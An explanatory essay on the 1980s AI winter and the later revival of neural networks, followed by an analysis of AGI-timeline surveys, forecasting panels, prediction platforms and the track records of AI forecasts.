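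Senator lists the technical faults that buyers discovered: brittleness, a lack of common sense, an inability to learn, and trouble with incomplete or uncertain information. He also points out that an expert system often automated only a small part of a professional's work. For example, diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that diagnosed illness perfectly would save the doctor little time.

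Expert-system shells sold badly because buyers still had to collect the knowledge themselves, which was most of the cost of an expert system. But the companies that sold shells declined slowly. Of the four best known, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019.

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, emerged at about the same time as expert systems and also began with disputed ideas, impressive prototypes and university start-ups. Haigh notes that the database industry thrived and produced Oracle, while most companies never developed the skills to use expert systems well. Oracle and other database companies eventually added rule processing to their products.

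DARPA withdrew from AI at about the same time as the Lisp-machine market collapsed. At the end of 1987 it abandoned Strategic Computing's flagship project, a self-driving vehicle. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, thought it should back only the most promising technologies and did not count AI among them. He cut AI research "deeply and brutally", in the words of the historian Pamela McCorduck. General cuts to the federal budget added to the pressure. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved the money to high-performance numerical computing.

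The programme still had successes. Its speech research went well, and its work on vehicles at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later self-driving cars. By 1995, a military logistics planner it funded had reportedly saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without achieving its main goals.

Haigh writes that events followed the worst case Drew McDermott described in Austin in 1984. That is broadly right, but the collapse took longer than the five years in McDermott's scenario. In 1989 the Fifth Generation project was still running and the main software companies were still in business.

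Measures of interest in AI fell for much longer than five years. Another Haigh article, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Senator counted 30 papers in 1989 and 16 in 1994 at a conference that accepted only AI applications already in use. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

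### What continued

Some of the decline was a change of labels. Companies kept building programs from if-then rules but called them business logic, and network-security firms used the same technique. Researchers who worked on learning from data often preferred the terms "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". By the 2010s, the main neural-network conference, which began in 1987, was much larger than the main general AI conference.

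IBM's speech group had never thought of its work as AI. Its director, Fred Jelinek, gave up on writing grammar rules and had the computer count which words follow which in a large body of text. Suppose a recording contains a sound that could be "there" or "their", just after the word "over". If the training text has "over there" 400 times and "over their" 100 times, the program rates "there" as four times as likely, without using the meaning of either word. The full method combined these odds with the odds that each word would produce the recorded sound.

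The group's largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence. Computers then became fast enough that by the end of the 1990s an ordinary PC could take dictation. Haigh observes that efforts to encode the background knowledge that speech recognition supposedly required had failed, so anyone who insisted on it would still not have a working system.

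Neural networks recovered after researchers found a good way to train the middle units, which they had lacked in 1969. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented the method, backpropagation, in *Nature* in 1986. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error.

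In the smallest possible case, an input x passes through a weight w to a middle unit, and the middle unit's value passes through a weight v to the output y, so that y = vwx. Let x = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 2, which makes the output 1, and let the correct answer be 1.4. With half the squared error as the quantity to reduce, its slope with respect to w is

(y − 1.4) × v × x = −0.4 × 2 × 1 = −0.8

The negative sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.08 to 0.58 and the output becomes 1.16, which is closer to 1.4. Real training would adjust v as well. The method needs units whose output varies smoothly. A perceptron's unit either fires or does not, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on its output and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

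Bell Labs used backpropagation to train networks to read handwritten digits, at first on examples from the US Postal Service, and commercial cheque-reading machines began using the technology in 1996. But neural networks remained marginal into the 2000s. They needed more data and computing power than most researchers had, and established AI laboratories had dismissed them long before. In her widely used 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss networks that learn from a random start, because none of the attempts had met with "any degree of success".

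### The recovery

In 2009 Hinton and two students went to Microsoft to try neural networks on speech. Within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. The more famous result came in 2012, when Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a competition to label photographs. The organisers supplied more than a million labelled examples for training. AlexNet had the right label among its five guesses for about 85% of the test photographs, against about 74% for the next-best entry, and it beat programs specialists had refined for years. Investors then put money into machine learning, eventually more than in the boom of the 1980s.

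AlexNet ran on graphics processors, chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Manufacturers had developed them to draw images, largely for video games, but the chips are also well suited to the arithmetic in neural networks. Neural networks therefore benefited from mass-market hardware, which had earlier ruined the makers of Lisp machines.

Backpropagation reached a wide audience in the year that conference attendance peaked, and its great public success came 26 years later. The winter's contribution to that delay is hard to estimate. More money in the 1990s would have supported more researchers and perhaps produced some useful ideas, but much of the data and hardware came from the internet and the games industry, whose growth depended little on AI funding. A fall in AI spending may therefore be a poor predictor of how long a technical advance will take, at least when the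 advance depends on what other industries are building.

### What caused the two winters

Researchers promised too much before both downturns. Simon expected machines to do any human work by 1985, and DARPA promoted Strategic Computing to Congress by promising direct military applications. But as Haigh points out in his article on the 1970s, people working on computer graphics and databases also made over-optimistic forecasts, which later products met and surpassed. Inflated promises help explain why funders were so disappointed, but not why AI in particular fell short.

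A better explanation is that each period's main method gave less and less in return for more work. In the 1960s each extra step of search multiplied the computation needed. In the 1980s each extra rule permanently added to the maintenance work, and rules for one field were little use in another. Haigh similarly writes of AI's longer history, in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), that methods which impressed on toy problems failed to scale up to practical ones. XCON is a partial exception because it did a real job for years, though only in the field McDermott had designed it for.

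This explanation fits both periods best, but it is easy to misapply while a method is still in use. Neural networks also seemed to have stopped improving by the time of Rich's textbook, but they lacked a good training method, data and computing power. Researchers now try to measure whether a method is still improving by using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. Nobody in the 1980s had anything comparable for expert systems.

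Dependence on a few public funders explains the downturn of the 1970s much better than that of the 1980s. In the 1970s ARPA paid for most of the field, and there were almost no AI products to sell. Haigh calls the bubble of the 1980s government-funded too, but that is hard to reconcile with the spending figures. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year on average, while companies invested about ten times as much in 1985 alone. The estimate for companies is rough, and including the Japanese and European programmes narrows the gap. Still, corporate buyers could have caused the commercial slump even if DARPA had played no part. University laboratories were more exposed to government cuts, because their grants still came largely from government.

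Hardware prices explain the Lisp-machine collapse. The 1970s had no close parallel because AI did not yet have its own hardware industry. Slow computers did hold researchers back then, but much faster ones would have helped a blind search very little because of the combinatorial explosion.

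## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys give a fairer sample of opinion than the famous predictions of Simon and Minsky, because surveyors ask hundreds or thousands of researchers the same question and count every answer, including the unremarkable ones.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013, two of which came from conferences on AGI and on the theory of AI. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than the one AI Impacts later used under the same name.

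AI Impacts has run its survey four times, most recently in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey but changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not directly comparable with data from the other surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

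The table's AI Impacts dates up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Those for 2024, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | Milestone | 50% date |
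| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 20% | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
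| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | HLMI; FAOL | 2042; 2098 |

Surveyed researchers forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six between those rounds, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the new venues do not explain the shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

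Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. From 2016 to 2023, the date for HLMI came 14 years closer, while the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey moved further away. Researchers may have learned something from ChatGPT about general ability that a list of tasks misses, but the HLMI date also seems to respond strongly to the mood in the field at the time.

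### From three answers to one curve

The curve that AI Impacts' analysts fit to each respondent's three points is a gamma curve, a standard curve for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, which is measured in years. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

F(t) = [1 ÷ (Γ(k) × θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. A computer looks for the k and θ that make the curve's three probabilities as close as possible to the respondent's, by minimising the sum of the squared differences.

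A respondent who gave the median answer to each of the three questions about HLMI in 2023 would have given a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. Other people's answers fit worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot generally match three points. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that a poorly fitted curve often matches two points and ignores the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later arrival from one in 10 to one in 5,000. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed.

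Averaging the curves matters more. For each future year, the analysts take the probabilities on all the individual curves and compute their mean. Suppose there are only three respondents, and for 2045 their curves give 90%, 40% and 5%:

(90% + 40% + 5%) ÷ 3 = 45%

One respondent in this group thinks HLMI by 2045 is almost certain, another thinks it very unlikely, and the middle respondent puts the chance at 40%. The average is 45%, although nobody in the group gave that figure. A newspaper report that "researchers put the chance at 45%" would not show how much they disagree.

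The median answer is 40%. Another method converts each probability to odds (90% is 9 to 1) and takes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three odds multiplied together. This gives about 41%. The results differ much more when someone is extremely confident. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean falls only to 43% and the median stays at 40%, but the geometric mean of the odds drops to 15%. If the sceptic says zero, the geometric mean is also zero. Adamczewski could not use this method because, for almost any year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

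In the real data, the mean misleads most about FAOL. The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, but a minority with high answers pulled the mean up to 25%. At later dates, a minority who remain sceptical pull the mean down instead. If the sceptic in the group of three never goes above 5%, the average can't rise above (100% + 100% + 5%) ÷ 3, or about 68%, however sure the other two become. Similarly, in Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the average FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

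Adamczewski recommended publishing the spread of individual forecasts beside the combined curve, and he was very confident that this would be an improvement. He also used the median instead of the mean, but had very little confidence that this was better. The shaded band around the average in the original charts shows how precisely the surveyors know the average, but is easy to mistake for the range of opinion. The band narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that respondents had not moved closer to agreement.

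### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts randomly assigns some respondents to name years for given probabilities and others to give probabilities for given years, so the two groups should hold the same views on average. In the 2023 survey, the group that named years forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the group that gave probabilities. The raw answers are similarly far apart. The median respondent in the first group said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. In the second group, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

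The same thing happened in 2016 and 2022, and also with narrower questions. When one group was asked how likely it was that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When another group was asked in what year the chance would reach 50%, at most about 15% of respondents named a year after 2043.

Nobody knows which group's answers are closer to what researchers believe. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely assumes such a year exists, and may encourage people to choose one within their lifetimes. People asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years may see a low number as the cautious choice. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. The framing effect is larger than the 13-year shift that made the 2023 survey famous, though that shift was real, because the questions had stayed the same.

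The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. By definition, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual's answers have to be inconsistent, but they were assigned at random, so it is very unlikely that the FAOL group happened to contain the sceptics.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to predict when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give later dates. AI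 Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group about the same jobs first. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests another explanation, that people expect humans to keep machines out of at least one job. The instructions told respondents to ignore such barriers, but some may have overlooked this.

The 2023 questionnaire also allows a rough check on both dates, because AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Suppose a researcher with ten years' experience says 40%. At that pace the whole distance takes 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 years, so 15 remain. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far short of the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area, and machines can't do everything until the last area reaches human level. The projections also assume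 a steady pace, while 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers. Combined with his other changes, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the 2047 that newspapers usually report from the same 2023 survey. Pooling is reasonable if the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers comes only from wording, but if respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not an estimate for either one.

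### Who answers, and who doesn't

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts invites do not reply, so its survey results could in principle differ greatly from the views of everyone invited. Suppose that 15% of those invited respond and 60% of the respondents hold some view. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 9%, if none of the nonrespondents hold that view, to 94%, if they all do. A bigger sample at the same response rate would not narrow that range.

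AI Impacts kept its survey invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong opinions about AGI would have no special reason to take part, and in 2023 it offered $50 for a completed survey. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people, which suggests that enthusiasts or activists did not dominate the sample. It also means that most respondents had given limited thought to the hard question they were answering.

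Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in the 2024 round and received 2,052 replies. AI Impacts then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Since nearly a quarter of those who replied should not have been invited, many of the other addresses were probably wrong too, so the true response rate among eligible researchers is uncertain.

Frontier AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so the people who build the most capable systems are probably under-represented. They know more than academics about unreleased models, but they may have joined these companies because they already expected AGI soon, and many have a financial interest in its arrival. Including more of them would probably make the average forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate. The existing samples may already lean towards optimism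 because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, people are more likely to work in a field if they think it has great potential.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. A change in where respondents studied could therefore move the average even if nobody changed their mind. The newest answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts collected them from people who had published papers in 2023, and published the results 21 months later.

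### Whether there is a consensus

People sometimes summarise these surveys as showing an expert consensus that AGI is achievable this century. That could mean researchers think AGI is possible, think it more likely than not by 2100, or are nearly certain it will arrive by then.

Nearly all the researchers surveyed seem to think HLMI and FAOL are possible. AI Impacts recorded the answer "never" as 100 million years in 2023, so even one such answer raises the mean enormously. Among respondents who named years, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, so at most 0.8% of them (784,000 divided by 100 million) can have answered "never". The mean for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,300 years, so nobody answered "never". A few people who thought HLMI impossible may have skipped the question, but more than 90% of those who saw each question answered it. Among respondents who gave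 probabilities, at least 85% put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or more.

Whether most researchers think AGI is more likely than not by 2100 depends on the milestone. For HLMI, they almost certainly do. Of the respondents who named years, at least 85% gave HLMI a 50% chance or better by 2073. Those who gave probabilities were more cautious, but their median for 2063 was already 50%. For FAOL, the average curve crossed 50% in 2116 in the 2023 survey and in 2098 in the 2024 survey, so the average forecast for 2100 only recently reached about even odds. Individual forecasts were deeply divided, and when Adamczewski plotted those for FAOL by 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

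The data do not show that researchers agree HLMI is nearly certain to arrive. Half of the group asked to name the year when HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing chose one within 50 years, but someone who thinks the chance will never exceed 70% has no good answer to that question except "never". The average HLMI curve reaches only 80% by 2110. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the median researcher gives an 80% chance by 2103, and a quarter of researchers give 25% or less.

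HLMI is also a harder standard than AGI, so anyone who thinks HLMI is likely by 2100 should think AGI at least as likely. The HLMI figures therefore understate support for AGI. However, the assumption that science continues undisturbed raises the figures. If a researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2100 on that assumption, but sees a 10% chance of a major disruption that would rule HLMI out for the century, her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

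Nearly all surveyed researchers think AGI is possible, and probably most expect it before 2100. But Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was set up partly to compare the two kinds of skill.

### What researchers think about the method

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the 1984 panel in Austin under its earlier name, published a report by its Presidential Panel that included a survey of 475 people. Respondents rated how likely scaling up current AI approaches was to yield AGI, which surveys about dates do not measure, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

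In a random sample of that size, chance would shift the result by only about four percentage points either way. Who chose to answer matters more. The association covers all of AI, including logic, planning and other branches whose researchers may have less faith in neural networks than the people who train them. The question is also loosely worded. By early 2025 developers were already using reinforcement learning after pretraining to make models reason at length, and one respondent might count further use of it as scaling a current approach, while another might count it as something new. The answers are now more than a year and a half old.

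Cybernews, a technology news site, ran a newer and much smaller poll, questioning 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said that they are enough. Only four people (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be built. AI Impacts' respondents also rarely answered "never".

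The Cybernews poll was open to anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including unreviewed preprints. With 103 respondents, the 52.4% figure has a margin of sampling error of about ten points either way, so the poll does not establish that a majority of researchers think a breakthrough is necessary.

The fall from 76% to 52% is also not good evidence of a change of mind, because the Cybernews poll had a middle answer, "might be enough". Some people who chose it would perhaps have called success "unlikely" on the earlier scale. If all of them had, the figure would have been 78.6% (52.4% plus 26.2%), close to the earlier 76%.

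Some people who doubt current methods still give early dates for AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 68 of the 103 respondents thought it was here or at most five years away. But 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Some presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Others may have read the questions loosely, because 23 people said that AGI exists and only 20 said that current methods are enough to build it.

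## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and their record

Every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives AI experts and superforecasters the same questions so that its organisers can later see who was more accurate. It started in June 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also take part.

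Experts on the panel disagree a good deal, and most are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between people and each person's uncertainty contributed about equally to the spread of forecasts. Profession explained very little of the spread. The organisers made 408 comparisons between groups of experts, such as economists and computer scientists, and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20.

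In the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances for 2039 and 2065 are roughly 20% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, under the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

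Panelists now also expect larger effects from AI. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

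### Forecasting a vote

Panelists forecast what the panel will later believe, because no measurement can settle whether AGI exists and a vote of informed people can at least settle the question. But the panel could overlook AGI when it arrives, or announce it too soon. Suppose a forecaster thinks the panel would recognise real AGI nine times in ten, and would wrongly declare it one time in ten. If she gives AGI itself a 50% chance by some date, her answer about the vote should be

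0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

and the vote makes no difference. If she gives AGI only a 5% chance, her answer should be

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

which is nearly three times her real estimate. The voting rule therefore matters most for small probabilities, such as the chance of AGI in the next few years. The institute also plans to run the panel only through 2028, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical unless somebody reconvenes it.

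An earlier question about the panel's future opinion caused a public dispute. In 2025 panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Readers objected that panelists were choosing the scenario that *best matched* events, so choosing "rapid" did not mean that everything in the description would happen.

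They also pointed out that the 23% was a forecast of vote shares, not a probability, because the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from such answers. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her average expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%, but if she reports the single most likely share, she answers 5%. Another expert might think rapid progress impossible but answer 25% because he expects a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway.

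The institute accepted both objections and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Another complaint was that even the slow scenario described very capable machines, so someone who expected little progress had no natural choice. A member of the institute's team replied that "best matching" covered that case and that the question was not meant to explore the extremes. The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion over vote shares by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

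### Metaculus and the forecasters who publish updates

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the answers into a community forecast. On 26 July 2026, the community forecast for the first weakly general AI system was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The forecast for the first general system, which requires a robot to build a model car, was October 2032, based on about 1,900. The 2028 date may partly reflect the time needed for someone to run the tests, since the question refers to a chatbot prize that is no longer held.

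Both dates are far earlier than the expert panel's 2050, and both used to be much later. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such lists of tests had fallen from about 50 years ahead to about five by 2025. They did not keep falling after that. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how forecasts by Metaculus and several named people have changed since 2023. It uses roughly the same milestone for all of them, the point when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

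Most of these forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including those of the Metaculus community, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Only Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

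Forecasters should respond to news, so such swings are not necessarily a fault. But a forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her own next change. If she now gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and thinks it 80% likely that she will say 50% in three months and 20% likely that she will say 30%, her expected future forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%, or 46%, so she already has reason to say 46% today. FutureSearch's author admits to roughly this feeling about his own next update.

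### Company leaders and "AGI 2027"

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates. In December 2024 Elon Musk said AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and he put the chance of it surpassing all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. In January 2025 Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI might be five to ten years away, possibly nearer five.

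Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of such warnings. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, which should help them forecast the next year or so. They also need to raise a lot of money from people who believe them, and it is hard to tell how much each factor affects the dates they predict.

*The State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), is the ninth edition of an annual review that makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions, one of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight describe observable events, such as an AI-led cyberattack that steals a leading laboratory's complete model.

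The report does not define it. The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade this prediction and contrasts it with forecasts from the expert panel and the AI Futures Project, which define their milestones. A system that passed Metaculus' easier list of tests in 2027 might fulfill the prediction by that standard but still fall far short of the panel's.

Since 2018 the State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partials and three misses. Some grades are generous. A prediction that investigators would look into a generative-AI company over the 2024 American election got a "partial" with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." The predictions also come without probabilities, which makes the 48% hit rate hard to interpret, because the same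 rate would be much more impressive for unlikely events than for likely ones.

### Twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines whether the famous early predictions of Simon and Minsky were unusual. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered from several decades of books, articles and interviews. They could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them.

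More than a third of those dates lay between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. If people had spread their dates evenly over the next 50 years, a fifth would have fallen there. Predictions whose dates had already passed without AGI showed much the same pattern as newer ones. Forecasters tended to put AGI about 20 years away whether they were writing in 1960 or 2000. This suggests that the dates reflected a wish to interest an audience without being checked soon, more than knowledge of the subject. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of another suspected bias, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

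Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and people have often cited this as a reason to ignore experts. AI Impacts later found that this was a mistake, because the spreadsheet column they had read as marking experts actually recorded what kind of argument supported each prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, people working specifically on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

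The clustering did not depend on that column, but the collection includes only predictions that people chose to publish and that somebody later noticed. A researcher who expects AGI in 200 years, or has no idea when it will arrive, is less likely to write an article about it, so the collection probably contains too many near dates.

Several current forecasts fall between 18 and 24 years away. In 2026 the panel's conditional medians were 24 years for experts and 21 for superforecasters, and researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 expected HLMI in 18 years. In 2016 researchers had expected it in 45 years, so their forecast shortened by 27 years in about eight years. It should not have shortened that much if people were simply choosing a comfortable number.

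### Predictions that came too early

Some predictions of recent progress have also been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site without a named author, had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. One was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The other misses were Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

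The number of radiologists is a good test of Hinton's advice but a poor test of his claim about ability, because a program could read scans better than a radiologist while hospitals still needed people for the rest of the job. Expert systems for diagnosis saved doctors little time for the same reason.

The one forecast on the list that came true was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 that year, enough for gold. The site credits the forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had disagreed about it with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. But neither man expected it to happen. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky gave it a probability of at least 16% and Christiano about 8%.

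Forecasting tournaments usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Yudkowsky's 16% scores (1 − 0.16)² = 0.71 and Christiano's 8% scores (1 − 0.08)² = 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, but it is misleading to call a forecast of 16% a "hit".

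Critics of the AI companies also score their own predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Someone who predicts every year that AGI will not arrive in the next one will be right every time but once, so a long run of such correct predictions is almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

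### Forecasts that fell behind

Since 2025, forecasts of measurable AI progress have mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with what happened over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. He found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18.

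Todd is assessing his own forecasts. He joined the expert panel in August 2025 and had publicly argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A finding that progress beat expectations therefore supports his general view, even where it counts against his specific forecasts. Independent figures confirm only part of his account.

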